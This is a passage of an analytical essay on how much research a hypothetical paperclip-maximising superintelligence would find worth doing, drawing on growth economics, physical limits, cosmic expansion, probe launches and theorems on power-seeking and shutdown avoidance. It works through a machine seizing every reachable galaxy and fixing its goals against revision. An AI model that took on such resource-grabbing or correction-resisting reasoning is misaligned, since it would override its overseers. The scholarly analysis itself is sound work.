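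After *k* attempts, each is equally likely to have produced the best technique, so the chance that the latest one beats all the others is 1/*k*. A tenfold increase in total attempts therefore brings only about 2.3 more breakthroughs, whether from ten to a hundred or from a million to ten million. A steady flow of breakthroughs requires a research effort that keeps growing.

That is true of any smooth distribution, but the size of the breakthroughs depends on the distribution. The table gives the expected yield of the best method found in each of three imaginary worlds where the average method makes 100 clips from a unit of resource.

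| How the yields of possible methods are distributed | Best of 10 attempts | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 200 clips | 182 | 199.8 | 199.9998 |
| Exponential tail: the chance of exceeding *x* clips is e^(−*x*/100) | 293 | 749 | 1,439 |
| Power-law tail: the chance of exceeding *x* clips is (50/*x*)², for *x* above 50 | 284 | 2,803 | 88,623 |

In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), the economist Charles Jones gives a general rule for how the best of *k* draws depends on *k* and the shape of the distribution's upper tail. The best draw is roughly the level that a single draw has a 1/*k* chance of exceeding. With the exponential tail, this level is 100 ln *k*, so the best yield grows logarithmically. With the power-law tail, it is 50√*k*. More generally, if the chance of exceeding *x* falls as 1/*x*^α, the best yield grows as *k*^(1/α).

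In the first world, the best yield after *k* attempts falls short of the ceiling by about 200/*k*. If excellent methods were scarcer, it would approach the ceiling more slowly. For example, if the chance of landing within a small distance ε of the ceiling were proportional to ε² instead of ε, the shortfall would shrink as 1/√*k*, and an agent with 10¹² units of resource should make about 63 million attempts instead of a million.

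The second and third worlds look almost the same after ten attempts, but after a million their best yields differ by a factor of about 60. An agent early in its research has little evidence about which world it lives in.

### Combining old ideas into new ones

The number of possible ideas to try may grow as research proceeds, because many new ideas are combinations of old ones. In 1998, the economist Martin Weitzman published a model in which researchers cross pairs of existing ideas, much as plant breeders cross varieties. Twenty ideas make 190 pairs, and two hundred make 19,900. In the model, the number of candidates soon exceeds anyone's capacity to develop them, so progress depends on how many the economy can afford to process.

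If ideas can combine in groups of any size, the number of combinations grows much faster. Jones remarks that the combinations possible with a child's chemistry set outnumber the atoms in the universe. About 270 ingredients are enough for this, even counting only which ingredients are used and not their amounts.

Each new ingredient doubles the number of combinations. In the world with an exponential tail, each doubling adds about 69 clips to the best yield, so the yield rises linearly with the number of ingredients and grows exponentially if that number does. Jones's model produces exponential growth with a much thinner tail than the power-law tail Kortum's model requires.

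This makes a large difference to the best amount of research if the agent can work out the value of every combination without using any resources. It should then spend about half its resources on finding ingredients. If it has to use resources to test every combination, then *k* is the number of tests, the yield is logarithmic again, and an agent with 10¹² units should spend about 4% on research. The economist Teng asks whether a growing stock of combinations sustains progress or crowds out fundamentally new ideas. Economists have studied this question more with models than with data.

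An agent that understands its subject doesn't have to try designs at random. Suppose a method has 1,000 independent settings, each right or wrong, and its yield is the number that are right. A random design gets about 500 right, and the best of a trillion random designs gets only about 611. But an agent that changes one setting at a time can find the perfect design in about 1,000 tests. It then has nothing left to improve, while an agent testing random designs could keep improving very slowly for longer than the universe has existed. Better science can therefore shorten a research programme as well as make it more productive.

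### What the history of technology shows

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. They define research productivity as the yearly percentage improvement divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculate that number by dividing spending on research by the wage of highly educated workers.

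| Case | What improves | Yearly fall in research productivity | Years for it to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy since the 1930s | Output from given inputs | 5.1% | 14 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Transistors per chip | 6.8% | 10 |
| Corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | Yield per acre | About 5% | 14 |
| Cancer and heart disease | Mortality | About 5% | 14 |
| US firms | Growth of the firm | About 10% | 7 |

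The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years throughout the period, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Across the whole economy, research effort rose by a factor of 23 while research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

The figure for the whole economy matters because individual technologies might stop yielding useful discoveries while new ones take their place, as electric power followed steam. If new fields fully made up for exhausted ones, research productivity across the economy would be stable, but Bloom and colleagues found that it fell.

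These findings are consistent with a power curve as well as with a ceiling. If the yield is *k*^β, where *k* is all the research done so far, each further 1% improvement takes the same percentage increase in *k*, and so more research than the last. When research effort has grown at a steady rate for a long time, β is roughly the growth rate of the yield divided by the growth rate of research effort.

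The ratio of productivity growth to research growth is about 5 for chips (35% divided by 6.8%) and about a third for the American economy (roughly 1.5% a year divided by 4.3%). An agent whose yield followed the pattern for chips should spend about five-sixths of its resources on research, and one whose yield followed the pattern for the economy should spend about a quarter.

Other evidence suggests a logarithmic curve. Since the 1950s, American corn yields have risen by a fairly constant two bushels an acre each year, rather than by a constant percentage. In 2022, the economist Thomas Philippon found that the productivity of whole economies also tended to grow by constant amounts. If research effort grows exponentially while yields or productivity grow linearly, they are logarithmic in research effort. The historical record fits something between a logarithmic curve and a power curve, with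 chips improving much faster than either crops or the economy. It does not yet resemble either of the two curves that flatten quickly.

### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

Economists dispute how to measure both the output of research and the effort that goes into it. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a constant percentage improvement, so a technology that improves by the same absolute amount every year shows falling research productivity by definition. They admit that a more accurate title for their paper, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

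Research spending is also hard to assign to a technology. Research productivity for chips fell by a factor of 8 to about 350, depending on which companies' spending is counted. If the data omit early spending, they exaggerate the decline. Researchers may also duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles their discoveries, but Bloom and colleagues calculate that productivity would still clearly decline if effective research had grown half as fast. In 2020, Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund applied the same method to China and Germany and found declines there too.

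The main recent challenge comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input had risen. Firms that patented more also grew more productive, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. The part of firms' growth unconnected to patents declined.

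Patents vary in how much knowledge they represent, and firms may have started to patent smaller inventions. But if patents had become much less useful, their relationship with growth should have weakened. The results give good reason to doubt that the 41-fold decline measures only the difficulty of discovery.

The Asterisk essay *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell, rather than harder to find. A paperclip machine has no customers, so this would affect it very little, even though it would matter a great deal to an economy. The figures for chips and crops are more informative about such an agent than those for the economy, because they measure physical results directly.

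Part of the decline may also come from the way people learn. *Below the Surface* (2026) contrasts two explanations: there is less left to find, or reaching the frontier takes more and more effort. The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patents at older ages and working in larger teams, as expected if each generation had more to study first. A machine that can copy what it knows has to learn it only once, so data on human research could overstate how quickly discoveries would run out for such a machine.

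### Cheaper research

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, examined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, and surveyed 637 scientists. The scientists said that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. According to Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

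The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Codreanu also told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not examine the quality of the untested hypotheses, so we can't tell how many discoveries the backlog contains. Still, we would expect such a backlog under Weitzman's model when candidate ideas become easy to generate but remain hard to test.

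A draw consists of a candidate and a test. If the candidate uses 60% of a draw's resources, cutting that use to zero allows only 2.5 times as many draws. Economists at Anthropic modelled a more detailed version of this in *How scientists use Claude* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, if AI did everything except physical work, scientific output on the same budget would rise 15 to 16 times in some fields, but three to four times in laboratory sciences, where physical work takes up about 40% of researchers' time.

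When research takes fewer resources, an agent can get further along a returns curve, but the curve's shape doesn't change. The table shows what an agent with 10¹² units of resource should do on each of the earlier curves if research suddenly takes a tenth of the resources it used to.

| Returns curve | Increase in research done | Resources spent on research before | Resources spent on research after |
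|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−*k*) | 8% | 28 units | 3 units |
| 1 − 1/*k* | 3.2-fold | 1 million units | 320,000 units |
| ln *k* | 9-fold | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| *k*^0.1 | 10-fold | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The agent does more research in every row, but its research share doesn't rise in any of them. The share can rise if some line of research previously required too many resources to be worth starting.

The curve changes if research keeps reducing the resources that later research needs. Codreanu and colleagues discuss the possibility that AI is an invention of a method of invention, which would speed up productivity growth for a long time. In an extreme case, each further unit of resources would multiply the amount of research done by a constant factor. A yield that grows logarithmically with research would then grow linearly with resources, and the agent should devote half its resources to research, as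 it should when evaluating combinations takes no resources. But if physics sets a maximum yield, faster research only gets the agent to that maximum sooner.

### How far away are the physical limits?

Bostrom thinks technology has a natural end point. In a 2009 essay on the future of humanity, he proposed the technological completion conjecture: unless research effectively stops, civilisation will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He uses the term "technological maturity" for the resulting state, in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to their feasible maximum.

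The conjecture could be false. Bostrom notes that some technology might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of effort to produce. Progress would then still end, but at a lower level of technology.

Known physics allows a rough estimate of how much improvement is left.

| Quantity | Present technology | Physical limit | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy from a kilogram of fuel | 8 × 10¹³ joules (complete fission of uranium-235) | 9 × 10¹⁶ joules (conversion of all the mass) | About 1,100-fold |
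| Speed of an interstellar probe | 17 km per second (Voyager 1) | 300,000 km per second (light) | About 18,000-fold |
| Energy for one 16-bit calculation | About 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules (recent AI chips) | About 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules | About 170,000-fold |
| Iron from a kilogram of average matter in our galaxy | About 1 gram | Nearly 1 kilogram | About 900-fold |

The limit on computing is based on the physicist Rolf Landauer's 1961 result that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. The figure in the table assumes a computer at room temperature that erases 1,000 bits in each calculation. A colder computer would need less energy, and one that avoided erasing bits could in principle need even less.

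The last row applies most directly to paperclips. Factories already waste little of their wire, so better machinery can't make many more clips from the same amount of steel. But only about a thousandth of the ordinary matter in our galaxy is iron, and a machine that could fuse hydrogen and helium into heavier elements might turn nearly all of that matter into clips.

Closing these gaps would take between 10 and 17 doublings. A technology that kept improving as fast as chips did would close the widest gap in about 35 years, and even one that improved by 1.5% a year would close it in about 800. Either way, rapid progress in these quantities would last for only a tiny part of a cosmic future.

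The amount of research needed is much less certain than the size of the gap. If the yield grows as the cube root of research, as the figures for the American economy suggest, a thousandfold improvement requires a billion times as much research as people have done so far. On the chip curve, it requires only about four times as much. On a logarithmic curve, an agent could never reach the limit and should stop far below it, because further research would use up more than it gained. Even if the ceiling is only a thousand times higher than present technology, an agent could therefore still have reason to do an enormous amount of research.

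The limits might also be wrong. Someone who made a similar table in 1890 would have left out nuclear energy and set the limit on energy from fuel more than a million times too low. A machine with a great deal at stake has good reason to check whether its physics is complete, even if it thinks it very likely is. But such a check is worth at most the gains from new physics multiplied by the chance of finding it.

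### Endless knowledge and a fixed goal

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that knowledge can grow without limit. He holds that every solution raises new problems, and that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow if they know how. The clearest support for endless knowledge comes from mathematics. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a mechanical procedure can list a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, those axioms leave some statements undecided. A mathematician can always add another axiom and prove theorems that were unprovable before.

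None of this conflicts with a ceiling on paperclips. Deutsch accepts that physics forbids some things, and it forbids making more than a kilogram of clips from a kilogram of matter. If science can raise the yield at most 900-fold, at most 71 further discoveries can each raise it by 10%, and at most about 680 can each raise it by 1%. Infinitely many discoveries may follow those, but their gains have to shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total.

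Computer science offers a possible exception. In 1967, Manuel Blum proved that some computing problems have no best program. For every program that solves such a problem, another solves it far faster on all but a finite number of inputs. An agent whose goal was to solve ever larger instances of one of these problems could find new programs useful forever if it had unlimited matter and energy. With a finite supply, it would face only finitely many instances, and one program would be at least as good as any other for those.

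The machine may never be sure that it has found the best method. No general procedure can prove even that a program is the shortest one that does its job, and judging a complicated factory is unlikely to be easier. But the machine can compare its yield with the physical limit, and the difference limits how much all remaining knowledge could be worth to it. Once its yield reaches 99.9% of the limit, it should spend at most 0.1% of its remaining resources on improving the yield further, however much science is left. That could still be a large amount, such as a million galaxies if the machine controls a billion.

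## How long is research worth when a whole cosmos is at stake?

Research takes time as well as matter. While a machine looks for a better method, stars burn their fuel and distant galaxies move out of reach. Philosophers have estimated these losses for human civilisation, and much the same figures apply to a paperclip machine that starts on one planet.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives are lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10¹³ stars. He assumed that computers powered by one star could do 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷. The stars could then support 10³⁸ simulated people at a time, so every century of delay loses about 10³⁸ lives, or 10²⁹ a second. Even if people had to be biological, with ten billion living around each star, the loss would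 be over ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concludes from these numbers that reducing the risk of never settling other galaxies matters more than settling them quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few million years loses only a small fraction of the lives they could support, while never settling them loses all of those lives. He calculates that cutting the risk of such a failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

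The size of the stakes doesn't affect this comparison. A thousand times as many stars would multiply by a thousand both the lives lost to each second of delay and the lives saved by each gain in the chance of success. So if delay is the only downside of research, larger stakes give an agent no reason to wait longer. How long it should wait depends instead on the fraction of its future that it loses each year.

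### The price of a year's delay

*The Precipice* (Ord 2020) puts that fraction at about one part in five billion, and *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) gives the calculation. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, a signal sent today at the speed of light can reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. Waiting a year shortens that range by about one light year. Volume grows as the cube of distance, so the reachable volume shrinks by about 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or roughly 3 of the 20 billion galaxies now within reach.

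By the same calculation, a delay of a million years loses 0.02% of the galaxies, 100 million years loses 2%, and a billion years loses about 20%. The fraction lost each year stays nearly constant until only our local group of galaxies is left, about 150 billion years from now. For a machine whose goal is to acquire as much matter as possible, the expansion of space therefore works like a discount rate of one part in five billion a year, with an effective horizon of about five billion years.

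Research that has to come before expansion therefore follows the same stopping rule as for a machine that discounts the future. Another year of it is worthwhile only if it is expected to raise the yield by a larger fraction than a year's delay loses. A million years of research is worthwhile if it raises the yield by more than about 0.02%, for example from 99.9 clips per unit to 99.93. The table shows the rule applied to four ways the yield might grow with time, assuming the research does not use up any matter.

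| Clips per unit after *t* years of research | When the machine should stop | Galaxies lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100 − 100e^(−*t*/1,000) | 15,400 years | 0.0003% |
| 100 − 100/(*t* + 1) | 71,000 years | 0.0014% |
| 100 ln *t* | 260 million years | 5% |
| 100*t*^0.1 | 500 million years | 10% |

Even on the first curve, where the value of research falls exponentially, the machine should study for three times as long as humans have had writing.

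A very large discovery would justify a much longer wait. Learning to fuse hydrogen and helium into iron might raise the yield about 900-fold. If that took ten billion years, the machine would lose 80% of the galaxies but still make about 180 times as many clips.

Ord points out that research can also help by making the spacecraft faster or more likely to succeed. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimate that probes launched at half the speed of light could reach 116 million bright galaxies, while probes launched at 99% of it could reach 4.13 billion. Even if they left ten billion years from now, the faster probes would still reach about seven times as many galaxies as slower ones launched today.

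How much the machine loses by delaying depends on unsettled physics. In his figures, Ord assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, has a constant density. If it grew denser over time, it would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, and the machine would have much less time. If it thinned out fast enough, the expansion would stop accelerating, and there would be no fixed limit to the galaxies within reach. Measurements favour constant density but don't rule out the alternatives. The machine would have good reason to study dark energy early, because what it learned would affect how long it should spend on everything else.

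### Launching first and studying later

The estimate that research loses one part in five billion a year assumes that the machine finishes its research before sending out any probes. It could instead send the probes and keep studying while they travel, which would make the loss far smaller.

Armstrong and Sandberg describe how a civilisation might launch the probes. Robots would first build a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, then use the power to mine the planet and put more solar collectors into orbit around the sun. Each new collector would speed up the mining. Assuming, among other things, a five-year wait before new material starts producing power, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the robots would take Mercury apart in about 31 years.

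The collectors then power launchers that fire probes at every reachable galaxy. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself from materials it finds on arrival. In the most demanding design considered, the launches use six hours of the sun's energy output. If the self-copying machine had to weigh 500 tons, the same design would need 11,400 years of that output, and the delay would put about 0.0002% of those galaxies out of reach.

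These designs go far beyond present engineering, and Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the most vulnerable. A grain weighing about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light. If such grains were ten times as common as they estimate, reaching anything beyond our local group of 55 galaxies would become difficult. A machine that was unsure about the dust should measure it before choosing a design.

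Even at the speed of light, the probes would take 30 billion years to reach half of the accessible galaxies. In the meantime, the machine could devote its whole home star to research, which would allow an enormous amount of it while using less than one part in 10²¹ of the stars within reach.

The machine can also send its findings after the probes. A probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light takes about 10 million years longer than a radio signal to cover a billion light years, ignoring the expansion of space. Anything the machine learns in the first 10 million years after launch can reach a galaxy that far away before the probe does. Messages sent after a billion years can no longer reach the most distant 20% of the galaxies, so colonies there would have to make later discoveries themselves.

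A colony can also take control of a galaxy and leave most of it unused until better methods arrive. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a typical star radiates only about 0.07% of its mass over its life. A machine that needs matter therefore loses very little by waiting. An agent that could use only starlight would lose much more, and Bostrom's estimate of lives lost per second counts unused starlight as this kind of loss.

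The cheesecake eater in If Anyone Builds It uses up one galaxy in a million years of tests. The timing of the tests matters a great deal, because if it ran them before securing its billion galaxies, the delay would lose it another 200,000.

### Instructions that cannot be revised

Launching early is less attractive if the machine can't correct its probes afterwards. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that a single decision-maker could set the probes' programming, which might then be unchangeable. The machine might want this, since a colony that accepts new instructions could also accept corrupted ones, and its goal might drift over billions of years.

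Any research that the fixed instructions depend on must then be done before launch, and the stopping rule applies to it in full. If there is a 0.1% chance that the instructions contain a mistake that would make every colony useless, the machine should be willing to spend up to about five million years finding and removing it.

But the machine could fix the goal and leave the methods open. Before the launch, it would need to be sure that its probes would copy themselves accurately and recognise a paperclip, but it could leave metallurgy until later. Sandberg and colleagues suggest something similar for a civilisation that is unsure of its values. If it can't renegotiate its plan after the launch, the plan should leave room for other values it might turn out to hold.

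### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues also argue that an advanced civilisation might have reason to wait over a trillion years. They call this aestivation, the summer equivalent of hibernation, and offer it as a possible explanation for why we see no aliens.

The argument starts from Landauer's result that the energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature. The radiation that fills space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and it is cooling as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will approach a floor of around 10⁻³⁰ degrees, where each joule could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. The energy in the Earth's mass would then power more computing than the whole observable universe could today.

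The floor also gives the civilisation a reason to stop waiting. Without it, the civilisation would always be better off waiting another year, like Pollock's immortal with the bottle of wine.

Computing near the temperature floor would require a pause of about 100 quadrillion years after each erasure. Sandberg and colleagues think it more realistic to start at 10⁻⁸ degrees above absolute zero, in about 270 billion years. The same energy would still allow about 270 million times as much computing as today. Research that consists of calculation would benefit too. If its yield followed the 1 − 1/*k* curve, the machine would do about 16,000 times as much research with about 1/16,000 of the resources.

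Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that there is no need to wait. Erasing a bit moves disorder somewhere else, and Sandberg and colleagues assume it has to go into the background radiation, but today's universe has many other places to put it. For instance, an engine running between a hot body and a cold one nearby can power the erasures and push the disorder into the colder body until the two reach the same temperature. The total number of erasures depends on how far the bodies start from that state, not on how cold the sky is.

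On this account, computing now doesn't use up anything that would be more useful later, as long as the civilisation keeps its waste heat out of the background radiation. Bennett and colleagues accept that waiting would eventually help, but only after the civilisation controlled all accessible matter and had used up every such difference in it. They add that the same holds for any activity that requires work, such as arranging matter in particular ways, which would include making paperclips.

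The reply removes the main reason to postpone research. A machine with good enough computers could do research immediately, improve everything it did afterwards, and still benefit from the cold at the end. Both sides leave out practical problems, such as whether any hardware could work at such low temperatures.

### What a 1% discount rate changes

All these long waits make sense only if the machine values clips in the distant future almost as much as clips today. At a discount rate of 1%, each year of delay reduces the value of the clips 50 million times as much through discounting as through the loss of galaxies. The machine should stop research after 95 years on the first curve in the table, and within about 30 years on the others. It should wait at most about 680 years for the 900-fold improvement. To justify a million-year delay, research would have to multiply the yield by about 10⁴³²¹,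 whereas the reachable universe contains fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Much lower rates have a similar effect. With a discount rate of one in a million per year, a million-year delay reduces the future's value by 63% instead of 0.02%. The machine can ignore the discount rate only if it is well below one in five billion per year.

Bostrom discusses a human version of this problem in his paper. He argues that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should always put safety ahead of speed, but that someone who cares only about people already alive has to balance the two, because those people may die of old age before the technology arrives.

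Sandberg and colleagues give several reasons to expect advanced civilisations to be patient. One is that a civilisation might discount only the time it experiences, and could switch itself off during a long wait. This would help a machine waiting for its probes to arrive, but not one that had to keep running to do the research.

The machine must also be secure. If it has a one-in-a-million chance each year of being destroyed while it remains in one solar system, it loses about 5,000 times as much by delaying as it would from the loss of galaxies alone. Colonies in other galaxies would remove most of that danger, so the machine has another reason to launch first and study later. It would have one more if rivals might claim the galaxies.

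Finally, the calculation assumes that the machine can always use more matter. An agent whose goal needed only one galaxy would lose nothing as the others moved out of reach. Waiting would do it almost no harm, but it might also gain nothing from a better yield.

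## Which goals call for little research?

Several kinds of agent seem to escape the argument for massive research, including one that needs only a single galaxy. Omohundro and Bostrom make claims about a very wide range of goals, not all goals, and Bostrom's reasons for leaving a technology undeveloped already cover some exceptions. Whether "almost any goal" is fair depends on how many exceptions there are and whether those agents really have little need to learn.

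### Haste and forbidden knowledge

The simplest case is a goal that steeply discounts the future. Suppose a machine halves the value of a clip for every hour it has to wait. A clip tomorrow is then worth less than a sixteen-millionth of a clip now, so a study that stopped production for a day would have to increase the yield more than 16 million times to justify the delay. The machine should hardly ever wait for an experiment, however much it controls.

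A goal that can be achieved quickly also calls for little research. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to improve its own mind or develop new technology would keep the person waiting. If the trip takes twenty minutes, research can't save more than twenty minutes, so research that delays the trip by longer than that is a mistake.

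Both exemptions limit how long an agent can spend on research more than how much research it can do. With a planet full of computers, the milk carrier could compare every possible route while it walked to the door. The calculation would be enormous by human standards but would not delay the milk.

Some goals rule out particular knowledge. Bostrom mentions agents whose final goals include being ignorant of certain facts, and remarks that an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Most such goals would rule out less knowledge than a desire to be stupid. An agent that wanted a cave to stay sealed forever could not look inside, but it would have good reason to study geology, since an earthquake might open the cave.

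An agent may even sacrifice resources to avoid knowledge that its goal does not forbid. In another of Gallow's cases, an agent that wants only paperclips will get a chance to hand over one clip. A reliable predictor has already given it 100 clips if it predicted that the agent would do so, and none otherwise. If the agent knows the prediction, it will see no point in handing over a clip, so the predictor will have foreseen this and given it nothing. If it doesn't know, and follows evidential decision theory, it will hand over the clip, because doing so is evidence that it has received the 100. The agent should therefore give up 90 clips to stay ignorant, since it then ends up with 9 instead of none. This reason to avoid knowledge applies only when somebody can predict the agent's choices, so an agent on its own doesn't have it.

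### Goals that leave nothing useful to learn

An agent might want Napoleon to have won the Battle of Waterloo. If nothing can change the past, all its actions are equally useless for that goal, and so is anything it might learn.

Other agents already know the best way to achieve their goals. An agent that wants only to avoid losing at noughts and crosses needs no more theory, because the perfect strategy is short and well known. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, could study chess for a very long time.

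A goal can be precise even when the best means of achieving it are unknown. The essay at If Anyone Builds It contrasts the cheesecake eater with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. The cubes are easy to define exactly, so the machine needs no tasting sessions, but it still has to find the best way of making them. Titanium makes up only about three parts per million of the ordinary matter in our galaxy, so learning to produce it from hydrogen and helium might increase the number of cubes about 300,000-fold. The cube maker therefore has far more to gain from nuclear physics than the paperclip machine does.

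An agent whose goal seems hopeless may still have reason to do research, because it has no better use for its time or matter. Suppose the agent that cares about Waterloo thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that physics allows changes to the past. It could study physics for a million years without losing anything it cares about.

### Thirty-two paperclips

Bostrom makes the same argument about an agent with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent could use extra resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32 and that each met the specifications. Each check would add less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as no other action had a higher expected value.

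Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent has made a mistake, and that each check cuts the remaining chance tenfold by finding and correcting errors but uses up the equivalent of one millionth of the goal's value. The table gives the gains in millionths of that value.

| Check | Chance of an error beforehand | Gain from the check | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 899 |
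| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 89 |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 million | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The agent should run only three checks. If each check used up a thousandth as much of the goal's worth, the agent should run six. Even if each used up just 10⁻³⁰ of the goal's worth, it should run only 27. But if checks used up none of it, every further check would have positive value, so the agent would never have a reason to stop.

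Bostrom states this condition, writing that the agent could go on "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". The condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Unlike the paperclip machine, an agent that wants only 32 clips has no other use for a galaxy, so it loses nothing by using one for checks. It would need some other reason to stop checking. For example, handling the clips might carry a one-in-a-million chance of damaging one unnoticed, the agent might want to finish early, or its designers might have made it treat using resources as a loss.

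The agent might also find a better use for the resources than counting again. Repeated checks remove only the errors they can detect. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the agent has misunderstood the word "paperclip", counting a thousandth time won't help, but studying its instructions might. If the clips have to last, defending them might be more useful than either. So Bostrom's reply shows that a modest goal doesn't by itself limit an agent's research. It doesn't show that such an agent would research without end, because even a tiny downside to further research is enough to stop it.

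### Goals that are never quite satisfied

In a 2010 paper on Omohundro's drives, Carl Shulman argued that steep discounting and bounded utility both weaken those drives. An agent has bounded utility if there is a limit to how much any outcome can be worth to it. The 32-clip agent reaches its limit, but other agents might only approach theirs. For example, a machine that values *n* clips at *n*/(*n* + 1,000,000) gets half of its limit from a million clips and 99.9% from a billion.

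This machine still prefers more clips to fewer. If the results of research were certain, it should therefore divide its matter between research and production in whatever way makes the most clips, just as an ordinary paperclip machine should. The bound changes its decisions only when the machine has to take a risk or give up something other than clips.

Suppose a line of research would raise output from one billion paperclips to two billion, but might destroy everything. An ordinary paperclip machine should accept up to a 50% chance of disaster, while the bounded machine should accept no more than about 0.05%. Bounded utility gives an agent a strong reason to avoid dangerous experiments, and perhaps to avoid fighting over resources, but no reason to avoid safe research that uses only matter.

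### Do most goals reward keeping options open?

Nobody can list all possible goals and count those that call for little research, but several researchers have tried to prove what most goals would favour. They mainly study power, and only some of their results also apply to knowledge.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that move among a finite number of states. A goal gives each state a reward, and the agent chooses the moves that bring the largest discounted total. In the main example, the agent irreversibly chooses to go left, go right or shut down. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. The left and right rooms each have two spots beyond the entrance. The agent can stay in either spot on the right, but on the left it can stay in only one and can visit the other only on alternate steps.

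Suppose a goal makes it best to go left. If we swap the rewards of matching spots in the two rooms, it becomes best to go right, because the agent can do on the right everything it could do on the left. Every goal that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, but some goals that favour right have no such partner. Turner and colleagues apply this method to all the ways of rearranging a given set of rewards, and prove that, under certain conditions, at least as many arrangements favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the alternative.

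This result holds for any discount factor, but it requires the larger set of options to contain an exact step-by-step copy of the smaller one, and few environments are that regular. Turner and colleagues prove a more widely applicable theorem for agents with a discount factor of 1, which care only about their average reward over an endless future. Such an agent can ignore everything that happens before it reaches the place where it ends up. If it could stay in any of 1,000 places, one of them shutdown, and the rewards were random, only about one goal in 1,000 would favour shutdown.

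At a discount factor of 0, the agent considers only the next state. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, it is as likely to go left as right, however much lies beyond each door. Turner and colleagues measure power at a state by the average reward an agent could get from then on, across many goals. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, power in the room on the right is 2/3, whatever the discount factor. In the corner of the left room where the agent can stay, power falls from 2/3 for the least patient agent to 7/12 for the most patient. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that greedier agents might tend to gather short-term power, and patient ones long-term power.

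The agents in these theorems already know where every action leads, so they have nothing to learn. But an appendix describes an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its world. While it acts at random, it can expect an average reward of 1/2. It soon learns how to reach three final states, and choosing the best of them raises the average to 3/4. Two more final states exist, but only one action in 10^(10¹⁰) leads to each. Finding both would raise the average to 5/6. That gain is a third the size of the first, and achieving it would probably take longer than any agent has.

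Another appendix shows that an option's average value can be a poor guide to how many goals it is best for. One path leads to three destinations, while a more direct one leads to only two of the same three. Over all goals, the best reachable reward averages 3/4 on the longer path and 2/3 on the shorter one. Yet the longer path is best for only a third of goals, because the shorter path reaches the best destination for the other two thirds. Research can be a similar detour, whose high average value comes from large gains for a minority of goals.

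### A superintelligence with random desires

Gallow doubts that random goals favour most of the means on Bostrom's list. In *Instrumental Divergence*, an agent called Sia gives every possible world a random score. The scores are independent and have the same expected value. In a single decision, Sia is therefore equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. This means there is no more than an even chance that Sia will prefer enhancing its mind or developing new technology to not doing so.

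Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards preserving its desires, choosing acts that leave less to chance, and choosing acts that lead to more choices later. When an act could lead to many different worlds, the good and bad ones cancel out and its score is close to the average, so it is less likely to be the best of several. Gallow thinks this gives some reason to expect less cognitive and technological enhancement, because the results of enhancement are hard to predict.

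The bias towards later choices works in the opposite direction. Suppose ten prizes arrive one a day, and the game ends when Sia takes one. Sia will take the first prize only one time in ten.

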